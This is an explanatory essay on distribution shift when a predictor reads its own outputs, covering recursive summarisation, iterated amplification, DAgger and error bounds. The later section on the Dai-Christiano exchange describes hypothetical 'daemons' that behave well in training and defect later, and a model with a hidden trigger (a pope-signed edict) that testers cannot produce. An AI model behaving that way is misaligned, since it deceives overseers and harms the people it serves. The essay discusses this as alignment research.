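# Distribution shift when a human-imitating predictor reads its own intermediate outputs

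## How a predictor comes to read its own answers, and what can go wrong

A human-imitating predictor is a machine-learning model that predicts what a person would write in reply to a text. Its developers train it on examples of people's replies until its outputs resemble theirs, a method called behavioural cloning. This requires human answers, which exist only for texts that somebody had time to read. A common way to handle a longer text is to split it up, run the predictor on each piece, and then run it again on the answers. The later runs take input that no person wrote, often of a kind that no person has ever answered, so imitating people may not work there.

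Collecting human answers to long inputs is slow mainly because of the reading. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, paid people to read whole books. Each book took over 12 hours on average to read, plus another hour to summarise, which is more than 50 times as long as one task on a small piece. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, calls it "largely impractical" to have people annotate long inputs. Meta's developers instead had an earlier Llama model summarise chunks of 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and then summarise the summaries. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, describes the same method. Even unannotated long texts are limited. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), natural documents approaching 128,000 to 256,000 tokens are scarce,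 and that model's developers rely heavily on synthetic ones. So a model that can accept a very long input may still have seen few human answers to inputs of that length.

### One file, 111 calls

In an invented example, a county keeps a 1,000-page inspection file on a steel road bridge, and an engineer asks which defects need repair before winter. The predictor learned from examples in which engineers read about ten pages and wrote half a page. A program cuts the file into 100 pieces of ten pages and runs the predictor on each. A run on a piece of the original text is called a *leaf call*, and each one in this example returns half a page on the defects in its piece. The program then joins the half-pages in groups of ten and runs the predictor on each group. These ten runs are *parent calls*, because their input contains answers from other runs, which are called *sub-answers*. One last parent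 call takes the ten resulting answers and writes the reply to the engineer. Leaf calls have *height* 0, the first ten parent calls have height 1, and the final call has height 2.

Each call takes at most ten pages, so every input is short enough for a person to handle. Of the 111 calls, 100 work on text that inspectors wrote. The other 11 work on *self-produced input*, which is text that the model or a copy of it wrote. The engineer sees only the output of the last call.

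### Where the final answer can go wrong

Suppose page 412 records a growing crack in a weld at pier 6, and the leaf call for that piece returns "surface wear at pier 6, no action needed". The middle call has no access to page 412, and nothing in its input looks odd, so it leaves pier 6 out, and so does the final answer. This is an *inherited error*, a mistake or omission in a sub-answer that the parent call cannot detect from its input. Better imitation in the parent call would not help, because a bridge engineer with thirty years' experience, given the same ten half-pages, would also leave pier 6 out.

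Even if all 100 leaf answers are correct and complete, the middle call may do badly because its input differs from the inputs in training. This *input shift* has two parts here. First, ten summaries in a row are a different kind of document from ten pages of an inspection report, even if engineers wrote the summaries. Second, the model's summaries have habits of wording that an engineer's lack. The predictor might therefore make mistakes that an engineer probably wouldn't, such as writing an eleventh summary instead of merging the ten, or giving too much weight to a stock phrase like "no immediate concern".

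*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a similar problem in practice. When the synthetic long-context data contained only questions grounded in the supplied documents, the model came to rely too heavily on such documents. The paper describes this as a risk in search applications, where much of the retrieved text is irrelevant. Irrelevant text can do harm even if it contains no false statements.

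*Doubt about the target* is a different problem, because it concerns what counts as a correct output. The predictor should output what a person would write on receiving these ten half-pages, but people might respond differently. One engineer might trust the half-pages and merge them, while another might find the prose strange and ask for the original file. If no person has answered an input of this kind, the training examples fit both replies equally well, so a model that matches people perfectly on every training input could still give either one.

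To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. Correcting the facts in the sub-answers while keeping the model's wording removes inherited error but leaves most of the input shift in place. Giving a person the uncorrected sub-answers shows how much of the loss any careful reader would suffer. Replacing the sub-answers with ones people wrote is less useful because it changes both accuracy and wording, so an improvement could come from either.

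### Making the target definite

An engineer can settle what the predictor should output by reading the ten half-pages and writing a reply. That reply is then the correct output for that input, and the predictor can imitate it. This is practical because the engineer reads five pages instead of 1,000. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training scheme built on records of how a person responds to a model's sub-answers. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' labellers judged each book summary only against the text the model had received.

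The predictor's target still depends on the engineer's instructions. An engineer told to take the half-pages as accurate will write a different reply from one told to flag anything suspicious. Either instruction gives the predictor a definite target, but the answer can still be wrong. An engineer who never sees page 412 writes a reply that doesn't mention the crack, and the predictor learns to leave it out. Wu and colleagues recognised this problem. They suggest that letting labellers consult the original when the summaries were contradictory or confusing might have reduced the build-up of errors, but their models' limited context length, among other things, prevented this.

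Imitation learning researchers had encountered this problem earlier. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied imitators whose outputs change their next inputs, such as a program that steers a car in a racing game. After one bad turn, the program faces stretches of road that the expert driver never showed it. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the current learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data and retrains the learner. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's task as saying whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done.

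One round of retraining is not enough, because retraining changes the model and the changed model writes different sub-answers. Christiano and colleagues keep updating their predictor of the human throughout training for the same reason.

### What the total variation bound guarantees

Learning theory has a standard limit on how much input shift can cost. Let $P$ be the distribution of training inputs and $Q$ the distribution of inputs in use. Score each output with a loss between 0 (as good as the person's reply) and 1 (as bad as possible), and call the average loss the error. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

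$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \, |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over every property an input could have. It is the largest gap between how often training inputs have some property and how often inputs in use have it. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some property separates them perfectly. The bound is then

$$\text{error on } Q \;\le\; \text{error on } P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

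The two distributions share a fraction $1-\mathrm{TV}$ of their probability. On the shared part, the training error limits the loss. On the rest, the bound assumes the worst-case loss of 1. With a training error of 2% and a total variation distance of 0.05, the error in use cannot exceed 7%. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) derive this form as a special case of a sharper bound in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*. They call bounds of this kind pessimistic because they assume the worst-case loss.

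The inequality also assumes that the right reply to a given input is the same in training and in use. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption for yes-or-no classification and adds a term for the average disagreement between the two rules for labelling inputs. Until someone settles the target, nobody can give that term a value, and a bound on the error has no meaning.

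The bound will often be useless when a predictor reads its own outputs. Suppose every leaf answer opens with "This section covers" and no training input does. That phrase separates the two kinds of text perfectly, so the distance is 1 and the bound on the error in use is 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Yet the phrase might not affect the predictor's output, since the distance measures how well an ideal judge could tell the texts apart, whether or not the differences matter for the task.

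Work on detecting machine-written text gives some idea of how large the distance might be. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), the distance must be above 0.5 for a detector to have a better than 90% chance of ranking a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. The paper's estimates of the distance fell as language models improved, which is mildly encouraging. But a parent call takes in ten sub-answers at once, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose a stock phrase turns up in half of the model's sub-answers and a tenth of an engineer's, independently each time, and nothing else differs between them. The distance is then 0.4 for one sub-answer and about 0.88 for ten together.

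A large distance between the inputs a model is tuned on and those it is used on does little to predict how well it will perform. Short and long inputs are easy to tell apart, so when a model is tuned on short inputs and used on long ones, the distance is near 1 and the bound is useless. *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025) reports that models tuned to follow instructions on short inputs generalise effectively to longer ones. But when the Llama 3 developers tuned their model only on short examples, they saw "significant regressions" in its handling of long inputs.

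Ben-David and colleagues point out another defect of the total variation distance, which is that no one can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a narrower measure that counts only differences on which models of a given class could disagree. This helps for simple classifiers, but Siry and colleagues doubt that it is enough for deep neural networks, which can fit even random labels, so their class hardly restricts them. For a large language model, then, the harm from input shift mostly has to be measured by experiment.

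### How errors add up over the calls

Suppose each call succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent. The probability that all 111 calls succeed is $0.99^{111}$, about 33%. A single path from one piece of the file to the final answer runs through only three calls, so the probability that every call on it succeeds is $0.99^3$, about 97%.

Which figure applies depends on the question. The answer to "What load limit did the 2009 inspection set?" is in one piece, so only three calls have to be right, provided no other call supplies a conflicting false answer. "List every open defect" is close to the 33% case, because an error on any piece can make the list wrong. Raising that to 95% would require each call to be about 99.95% reliable. The question about winter repairs probably falls in between. If a dozen pieces matter and they are spread over all ten groups, 23 calls have to succeed,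 and the chance of that is about 79%. Repetition in the file helps a lot. If inspections in three different groups recorded the crack and one mention is enough, the chance of keeping it is about 99%, and nearly all the remaining risk is in the final call.

A success rate of 99% is probably too high for the parent calls, because their input is the unfamiliar kind. If leaf calls succeed 99% of the time and parent calls 90%, the chance of no failures drops to about 80% for the single path and about 11% for the full set. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since every call runs the same model. If the model misreads an inspector's abbreviation once, it will probably misread it everywhere. Such clustered errors make a run with no failures more likely than 33%, but they also remove much of the benefit of having three separate mentions of the crack.

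One failure can also cause others. Ross and colleagues consider an imitator with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's inputs, working through $T$ steps in which each output affects the next input. It can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average, because after the first one its inputs may no longer resemble those in training. For a path of three calls with a 1% error rate, the bound is a tolerable 0.09 expected mistakes, compared with 0.03 if errors were independent. In some designs, such as Wu and colleagues' system, each call also receives the summaries of earlier pieces. A chain could then run through all 100 leaf calls, and $T^2\epsilon$ would be 100, so the bound would not rule out a mistake on every call.

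Training on the situations the learner reaches lowers the limit to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the later loss if the expert takes over from that point. $u$ is small for a car that a driver can steer back onto the road, but not for the crack on page 412, because an expert working from the half-pages cannot recover a detail that the leaf call dropped. Training on self-produced input can therefore teach a parent call to handle strange text, but not to restore that missing detail.

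Information can be lost even when no call fails. Suppose a bearing on the bridge shifts by one millimetre a year, and thirty annual inspections each record a movement within tolerance. Each leaf call reasonably leaves the movement out of its half-page on defects. All 111 calls do their own tasks correctly, but the engineer never learns that the bearing has moved three centimetres. Wu and colleagues raise the same worry about novels, where each small sign of growing love or resentment may be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together the signs form a main theme.

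## Iterated amplification: a human predictor trained on transcripts

Some tasks, such as designing a city's transit system or securing a large computer network, are too large for any person to carry out or even judge. Christiano and colleagues proposed *iterated amplification* to train models on such tasks while people do only small pieces of work. According to OpenAI's post *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method assumes that a person looking at a piece of the task can name smaller parts of it, and that a person can do the smallest instances directly, for example by deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious.

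### The expert, the assistant and the predictor

The method involves an expert and two models. The expert, H, knows how to split up questions. The assistant, X, learns to answer them. The human predictor, H', learns to do what H does when working with X, so that H doesn't have to handle every question.

To answer a question $Q$, H writes a sub-question $Q_1$ and X returns an answer $A_1$. H reads it and writes the next sub-question. After a fixed number of sub-questions, $k$, H writes the final answer $A$. The record is a *decomposition transcript*:

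$$\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A).$$

Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, which produces transcripts.
2. H' trains on the transcripts.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs, so it learns to give the final answer directly, without sub-questions.

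| Entry | Source in process 1 | Source in process 3 | What H' does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | The question distribution | The question distribution | Reads it |
| $Q_i$ | H | H' | Learns to predict it |
| $A_i$ | X, or a lookup | X, or a lookup | Only reads it |
| $A$ | H | H' | Learns to predict it |

Neither H nor H' ever sees the whole text or data set that a question is about, so both can do lookups by asking *primitive questions*, which return a correct fact from the source without involving X. In the bridge example, this would let the engineer open page 412 after reading a doubtful half-page. H can then detect some errors that a parent call would otherwise inherit, if H thinks to check.

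The bridge program runs its parent calls every time someone asks a question. In iterated amplification, only X remains after training, and it answers in a single call. If H' mishandles an unfamiliar sub-answer during training, X learns to reproduce the bad final answer that results.

H' reads the answers of another model, X, but X learned to write them by copying the final answers of H'. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes a version in which one model does both jobs, so it reads its own answers.

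Christiano and colleagues note that H' faces input shift because it has to predict how H will respond to X's sub-answers, which change throughout training. This is why the four processes run at the same time. Evans and colleagues first explain the method in a simpler order, where the model learns from all the human demonstrations before training on its own solutions, but they add that in practice the steps would run in parallel. A model trained in the simpler order would have no examples of people combining its later answers.

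Process 3 also slows the change by taking sub-answers from a version of X whose parameters are a running average over about 1,000 batches of training data, rather than from the latest version of X. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

### One question, early and late in training

One of the paper's test tasks is to find the shortest route between two points in a network of one-way links. Here H is a short program. To find the distance from $x$ to $y$, it looks up whether a link joins them directly and, if so, returns 1. Otherwise it queries X for the first point on the route and looks up whether that point is a neighbour of $x$. If it is, the program queries X for the remaining distance and adds one. If not, it returns the symbol "?", which marks inconsistent or inconclusive sub-answers.

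Take an invented network of eight points. The shortest route from point 2 to point 3 goes through 5 and takes three steps, while a detour through 6 takes five. The same question could produce these transcripts at different stages:

| Stage | X's first point on the route | Neighbour of 2? | X's remaining distance | H's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | No | (H stops before asking) | ? |
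| Middle | 6 | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| Late | 5 | Yes | 2 | 3 |

X's early answers are random. Training starts on networks of eight points and sixteen links, where each point has two outgoing links on average, so a randomly chosen point is a neighbour only about a quarter of the time. Many early transcripts therefore end in "?". Since X copies final answers, it learns to output "?" too, and H' then has to handle "?" as a sub-answer.

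X improves because H can answer some questions without it. When two points are directly linked, H answers that the distance between them is 1, and X learns to copy that answer. When the question is which point comes first on a route, H gets one candidate from X and a second either from X or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If neither candidate is a neighbour, H returns a random neighbour. If both are, H asks X for each candidate's distance to the destination and keeps the closer one. X therefore learns first to name any neighbour, and later to name neighbours closer to the destination.

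The middle row contains an inherited error. Point 6 is a real neighbour, and the remaining distance from it is 4, so the program has no sign that a shorter route exists. H' should answer 5 here, because H would.

H' would get little practice at adding one to a sensible distance if it trained only on early transcripts, and it would rarely see H reject a point that is not a neighbour if it trained only on late ones. But the sub-answers are short strings of symbols throughout, and only their accuracy and consistency change. A parent call on the bridge file would also have to handle changes in wording.

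### The likeness to DAgger

In both iterated amplification and DAgger, an expert responds to situations that a model has produced, and another round of training follows. Christiano and colleagues compare their method to Expert Iteration rather than DAgger. In Expert Iteration, a model learns to imitate the results of a search that uses the model itself.

In the first round of DAgger, the expert normally acts alone. In round $i$, the expert chooses each action with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner chooses the rest. The expert labels every situation encountered, whoever was in control. The average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds must approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best.

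In the DAgger paper's racing game, training on more laps by the expert did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The paper's handwriting experiment is closer to a predictor reading its own outputs, because the program read a word one letter at a time and used its guess at each letter as part of the input for the next. It got 82% of letters right without using the previous letter, 83.6% after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain from DAgger was small, but only a small part of the program's input came from its own guesses, whereas nearly all of the input to a parent call comes from the predictor.

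DAgger's guarantee is that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learners trained along the way satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

$J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\hat\pi$ is that learner and $\pi^*$ is the expert. As before, $u$ limits what one mistake can add to the later cost. $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss, on the situations from all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy (a rule for choosing actions) picked in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The last term does not grow with $T$, but for a path of three calls, whose total cost can't exceed 3, even a modest constant could make the bound useless, though more rounds shrink the constant.

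The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The expert can give the right action in any situation the learner reaches, however odd.
- Some policy available to the learner fits the expert's labels well, so that $\epsilon_N$ is small. Disagreement between experts raises it.
- The learning method has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Ross and colleagues obtain this from strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters.
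- Mistakes are recoverable, so that $u$ is small. Otherwise $u$ can grow with $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning.

DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over directly to iterated amplification, for two reasons. First, in process 1, X writes the sub-answers but H writes the sub-questions, so only the sub-answers are *on-policy data*, meaning data that comes from the current version of the model. If H' begins process 3 with a sub-question that H would never ask, the rest of the transcript is unlike any that H produced, and H' has no example of how to continue. A closer copy of DAgger would let H' write the sub-questions while H recorded at each point what to write instead. Second, DAgger's analysis treats the environment as fixed, but in iterated amplification the environment includes X, which is still learning.

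Researchers also disagree about how much DAgger improves on plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the expert's action and is the usual loss for training language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one policy at every step, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the number of steps, as in DAgger's guarantee. Without further assumptions about the set of policies, consulting the expert during training cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, scaled for the length of the task, did not grow as the task got longer.

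This seems to suggest that H' could do without transcripts containing X's answers, but I doubt that the result extends so far.

The proof works by showing that the learner's whole runs stay close to the expert's. For the bridge file, the leaf calls would have to produce half-pages that an engineer might have written, in which case the parent calls would receive little unfamiliar input anyway. The proof also assumes that the model can represent the expert's exact policy. The training data would have to be complete expert runs, so engineers would have to do all 111 calls themselves, whereas in iterated amplification H does one level of the work and X supplies the rest.

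There is some evidence that cloned language models drift away from the expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared a student model with its expert on ten software problems, with 50 runs per model. The researchers converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and measured how far apart the two models' histories were. The gap widened over the course of a run, even though the student had trained on the expert's behaviour. Like total variation distance, this gap doesn't measure how much harm the drift does. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) returns to DAgger as a remedy for this kind of drift.

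### Results on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five problems with known solutions, and counted how often training called on H:

| Task | What X has to work out | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after $k$ repetitions of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones | 6,000 |
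| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, they trained a model on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. X learned at worst modestly more slowly, although it never saw the correct answers to the larger problems. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The paper puts the number needed from H at "tens of thousands", though two of the five tasks took fewer than 10,000 queries.

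The method saves the expert's work but roughly doubled the computation per question. The system calls both X and H' between 3 and 10 times to produce each final answer that X learns from. X then trains on each answer about 10 times, so producing the answers takes about as much computation as learning from them.

Nearly all of X's training answers came from H'. Late in training, a single batch contained 3,200 or 6,400 questions, depending on the task, while H handled only 6,000 queries in the entire run on sequential assignments. If H' had often mishandled X's sub-answers, X could hardly have come so close to the supervised model, so H' coped with changing inputs on these tasks. It is less clear how much the continual updating helped, because X was compared with a supervised model and not with a version in which H' stopped updating.

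The paper's accuracy curves for permutation powering also show inherited error. At each level of difficulty, H' with X's help was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. X was in turn less accurate than that combination, which it was learning to imitate.

### What a hard-coded expert leaves out

H was a program in all five tasks. OpenAI wrote in its post that using a real person "introduces complications, so we haven't done this yet". Using a program removes most of the doubt about the target, because the program specifies a response to every possible sub-answer. If the sub-answer is nonsense, the program returns "?" or picks a neighbour at random. A person might ask again, guess, or conclude that the question was badly put.

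Consulting the program also takes little time. If a person took ten minutes per query, the 24,000 queries for shortest path would take 4,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples, partly because predicting a person might require a high-quality language model.

The inputs were also unusually simple, with a vocabulary of only 10 to 30 symbols per task. In the largest networks, there are 64 possible answers, apart from "?", to the question of which point comes first on a route, so a few thousand transcripts could give H' many examples of each. Transcripts can't cover every possible half-page of prose in this way. Evans and colleagues point out two further limits: each task had its own freshly trained model, and each problem broke down into smaller problems of the same kind.

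The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training loop can work. A predictor that learns from a few thousand decompositions can keep up with a changing assistant and train it to solve problems the expert never solved outright. But the experiment is weak evidence about imitating people. Christiano and colleagues say it does not address whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that would result. In 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other implementation and no published research on natural-language tasks. They also thought people's usual ways of solving problems were unlikely to yield the most useful decompositions, so experts would need training too.

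### Coverage of the sub-questions

X's inputs can shift too. X trains on questions from a chosen distribution, but it also receives sub-questions from H and H'. If those sub-questions are rare in the distribution, X will answer them badly, and its errors will carry over into the answers of even a perfect H'.

In permutation powering, for example, the developers dealt with this by training more often on small problems. To find where an item ends up after 45 repetitions of a shuffle, H asks about 22 repetitions, which leads to questions about 11, then 5, then 2. If training drew the number of repetitions evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of questions would concern 2 or 3 repetitions, although every larger problem depends on them. The developers instead gave each range between successive powers of two an equal chance, which raises that share to 20%.

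They could do this because they knew in advance which sub-questions the program would generate. Christiano and colleagues say that for a realistic task, the designer might start with questions that are interesting in their own right, and would then have to build a distribution that also covers the sub-questions. An engineer's question about winter repairs might lead to one about what a particular inspector meant by an abbreviation in 1994, which nobody would have thought to include. People disagree about whether repeatedly decomposing real tasks leads back to questions that a model can handle.

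## The dispute over whether decomposition leads back to familiar inputs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, and Paul Christiano, first author of the iterated amplification paper, argued about this in 2018 in the comments on Christiano's forum post *Open question*. The post asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a goal-directed process that performs well in training for reasons of its own and may stop doing so when conditions change. Christiano said he hoped to avoid large input shifts by constantly retraining the model. Dai asked how that could work once AI systems run so fast that human attention becomes scarce relative to their speed.

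Christiano's answer was that people would eventually stop doing the training themselves. They train the first version of the model for the inputs it will receive next, and later each version trains its successor. It works through questions at length to produce target answers and chooses which situations the successor should be trained on. Christiano thought that if a version behaves well on its current inputs, there is some hope that its successor will behave well on the next ones.

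In these discussions, HBO stands for *high-bandwidth overseer*, a person who takes in a lot of information at once, like the engineer with ten pages. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised arrangement in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Iterated amplification is an attempt to approximate HCH with a trained model.

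### Dai's four conditions

Dai thought Christiano's plan was "pretty iffy" because it depended on at least four things:

1. A small set of human examples represents every important part of the overseer's reasoning. The set has to be small because people's time is expensive.
2. Every future task breaks down, perhaps over several steps, into sub-tasks that call for the same kind of reasoning.
3. In each round, the model knows how to split a task into sub-tasks that are close to its own training inputs.
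4. Each version can predict its successor's inputs well enough to produce training data for them.

### Gaps in the data and limits of the people

Christiano saw no reason to separate the first two conditions. He said the goal is to find training data that describes a "universal" core of behaviour, a set of skills that is enough for any task if the model can keep splitting the task up. Dai replied that there are two separate risks. People working this way might not have such a core, or they might have one but the data might miss part of it.

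Dai is right to separate the two problems, because they need different remedies. Suppose the predictor mixes up a bridge's piers when two inspectors number them from opposite banks. If engineers can work out the numbering from the same half-pages, the developers should collect more examples of them doing so. If the engineers mix up the piers too, more examples will only train the predictor to make the same mistake. Giving the engineers longer inputs might help, but longer inputs vary more, so a small data set covers them less well.

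Dai suggested that a complete core might be easier to train with a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees very little at a time. Even then, ten-word messages from a 1,000-word vocabulary allow $10^{30}$ combinations, so the training examples can't cover every input and the model still has to generalise.

Speed makes coverage worse because the program makes far more calls than an engineer can answer. Suppose the bridge program handles 1,000 files a day, which takes 111,000 calls. An engineer who needs ten minutes per call can answer 48 of them in an eight-hour day, or about one in 2,300. A kind of input that turns up once in 10,000 calls will occur about 11 times a day, but an engineer answering randomly chosen calls will see it about once in 208 working days.

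A fast imitation that remembers its earlier work may, after a few hours, have read more than any person could. All its training examples come from people who had not read that material, so a predictor could fit them perfectly and still ignore most of what it has read. The bridge program avoids this problem because each call starts afresh with at most ten pages, which an engineer can read in full.

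### Whether simplification leads back

The third condition matters most for a parent call that receives a strange sub-answer. Dai doubted that a model could obtain a description of its own training inputs that was simple enough to reason about. Christiano replied that the model needs only something that points it back towards the inputs on which it imitates people competently, such as "an appropriate notion of simplicity".

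This is a good answer to Dai's doubt. In permutation powering, H' can keep halving the number of repetitions until it is small, without knowing which problems were in the training data. Similarly, an engineer can break a question into simpler ones without knowing what other engineers have answered.

Dai then asked what would happen if the path back went through an area where the model had no training. Christiano did not reply to this point in their exchange. The objection is serious because the first step back already requires running the model on an unfamiliar input. Christiano's proposal must therefore also assume that the model can simplify inputs it can't answer reliably. This is often plausible, since finding the name of a bearing in a muddled paragraph is easier than deciding whether the bearing is safe. But it depends on how the particular model generalises, and the argument from simplicity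 does not establish it.

Small differences in this ability can matter a lot. Suppose each unfamiliar question leads to four sub-questions, each with an independent 20% chance of being unfamiliar, while familiar questions lead only to familiar ones. Each unfamiliar question then produces 0.8 more on average, so they eventually die out, and the total averages five, including the first. If the chance is 30%, each produces 1.2 more on average. With no limit on the number of levels, there is then about a 40% chance that the unfamiliar questions never die out.

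Christiano did not say which notion of simplicity would be appropriate. The probability a model assigns to a text is one possible measure of familiarity, but it can mislead because models often assign high probability to their own stock phrases. A model might rate "This section covers" as ordinary even if no engineer ever opened a half-page that way, and the measure would then miss the kind of input shift it was supposed to detect.

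### Two confused half-pages

Suppose a middle call on the bridge file receives this sub-answer: "Bearing B2, pier 4: monitor as before until replaced, replaced, see above, continue monitoring." No engineer would write this, and the predictor has no example of how to merge it with nine other half-pages. If the program allows lookups, the middle call can send a leaf call a simpler question: "Do pages 231 to 240 record a replacement of bearing B2, and if so, when?" The leaf call reads those pages and returns "Yes, in June 2016," a clear answer of a kind that engineers often write.

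Simplification works here because the confused text still names the part and the new question goes back to the inspectors' own words. Consistent with Dai's objection, the middle call had to write that question while reading unfamiliar text, but it only had to recognise the name of a bearing and a doubt about its replacement.

Suppose another sub-answer reads, "Strain gauge, pier 6: 41, 41, 41, 41 over four years, winter and summer, as before, no damage seen." This is also an odd half-page, and the middle call simplifies it to "Strain at pier 6 is steady, with no damage." The final call merges this familiar-looking sentence without difficulty. But a working gauge's readings would normally vary a little with temperature and traffic, so four identical values suggest that the gauge has failed and that nobody has been measuring the strain.

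The simplification removed the input shift but introduced an error that the final call inherited. An engineer might have noticed the repeated number in the odd half-page, but could not have detected it from the simplified sentence alone. The program could pass on both the half-page and the simplified sentence, but then the final call would have to read unfamiliar text again. Asking a simpler question about the source is usually safer than rewriting the answer, though it requires another call and the source must still be available.

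### Inputs that nobody can prepare for

Dai's last condition was that each version must predict its successor's inputs. Dai thought this would be hard because the world contains other agents, some of them hostile. Christiano replied that unpredictable inputs are not a problem in themselves. If a model behaves well in training but fails *malignly* on some other input, meaning that it acts against its users, it must be able to tell that input apart from the training inputs. The hard cases are therefore inputs that the model can recognise but testers can't produce.

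His example was a model that kills everyone when it receives an edict signed by the pope. Testers can't produce the signature, but if they understood the model's internals, they might find the part that checks it and see what the model does when the check succeeds.

This reply covers only malign failures. A predictor may write an eleventh summary instead of merging ten because it is bad at merging summaries, without recognising any special signal. Christiano called such failures *benign* and said he did not expect to prevent them in general. Input shift probably harms a parent call mostly through benign failures, which his argument does not address.

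A better reply for self-produced input is that developers don't have to predict it. As in DAgger, they can run each new version and train it on good responses to the inputs it actually receives. This doesn't cover changes from outside, such as when an inspector words a report to hide neglected repairs.

Dai also objected that Christiano now seemed to need both constant retraining and techniques for controlling a model's worst behaviour, which he had presented as separate reasons for optimism. Developers would not need constant retraining to keep the model aligned if they could guarantee good behaviour on every possible input. But if the guarantee covered only some inputs, the model would still have to predict the next inputs to make sure they were covered. Needing both methods lowers the chance of success. If two independent methods each have a 70% chance of working, there is a 91% chance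 that at least one works but only a 49% chance that both do.

### Strange messages between perfect copies

Dai also worried that human overseers might themselves respond badly to unusual inputs. Christiano agreed that this was an additional difficulty, but at the time he was somewhat more concerned about accidentally creating goal-directed processes. One source he mentioned was "weird memetic patterns in the amplification step", meaning roughly ideas that spread because each reader passes them on.

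HCH is a useful case here because it contains no imitation error. Suppose a perfect copy of one engineer answers every call on the bridge file. The copies can exchange only half-pages, must return an answer, and remember nothing of each other's work. In an ordinary office, the engineer could sleep on the problem or telephone a colleague who thinks differently. These restrictions may make the copies' answers differ from what the engineer would normally write.

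Caution could build up across levels. Suppose that at each level a copy changes 10% of the remaining "sound" verdicts to "monitor" to be safe. After two levels, 19% of the verdicts have changed, and after 20 levels, 88% have. No copy corrects the trend, because they all have the same habit. Mixing engineers with different habits or using longer notes might help.

The effect is small for the bridge program, which has only two levels above the leaf calls. In a much deeper tree, messages near the top might be unlike anything people wrote in the training examples, even if the model imitated people perfectly. Dai's first condition would then fail unless the developers also collected human replies to those messages.

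### Passing on uncertainty instead of error

Another forum post, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposes an agent that ignores any effect its actions might have on other agents' decisions, and suggests using it to simulate HCH. One commenter worried that HCH's recursive structure would amplify small flaws in the learned model of a person. Another thought this might be manageable if the model was not overconfident about its own accuracy, and hoped for "compounding uncertainty rather than compounding errors".

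The same commenter pointed out that people who provide training data for iterated amplification know that an approximate model is answering their sub-questions, so they can show the predictor how to treat an answer with suspicion. A person in HCH would be consulting perfect copies and would have less reason to check their answers.

Suppose each of the three calls on a path through the bridge file reports 90% confidence in its work and is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the calls pass these figures on, the final answer comes with a confidence of about 73%. This doesn't reduce the number of errors, but it warns the engineer, who can then decide to open the file. For a question that needs all 111 calls to succeed, the combined figure will usually be low, and the engineer won't know where to look unless the calls also report which pieces had low confidence.

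Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so it is easy to combine their confidence figures wrongly. When three half-pages each report a crack with 80% confidence, the chance that at least one is right is 99.2% if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they are either all right or all wrong.

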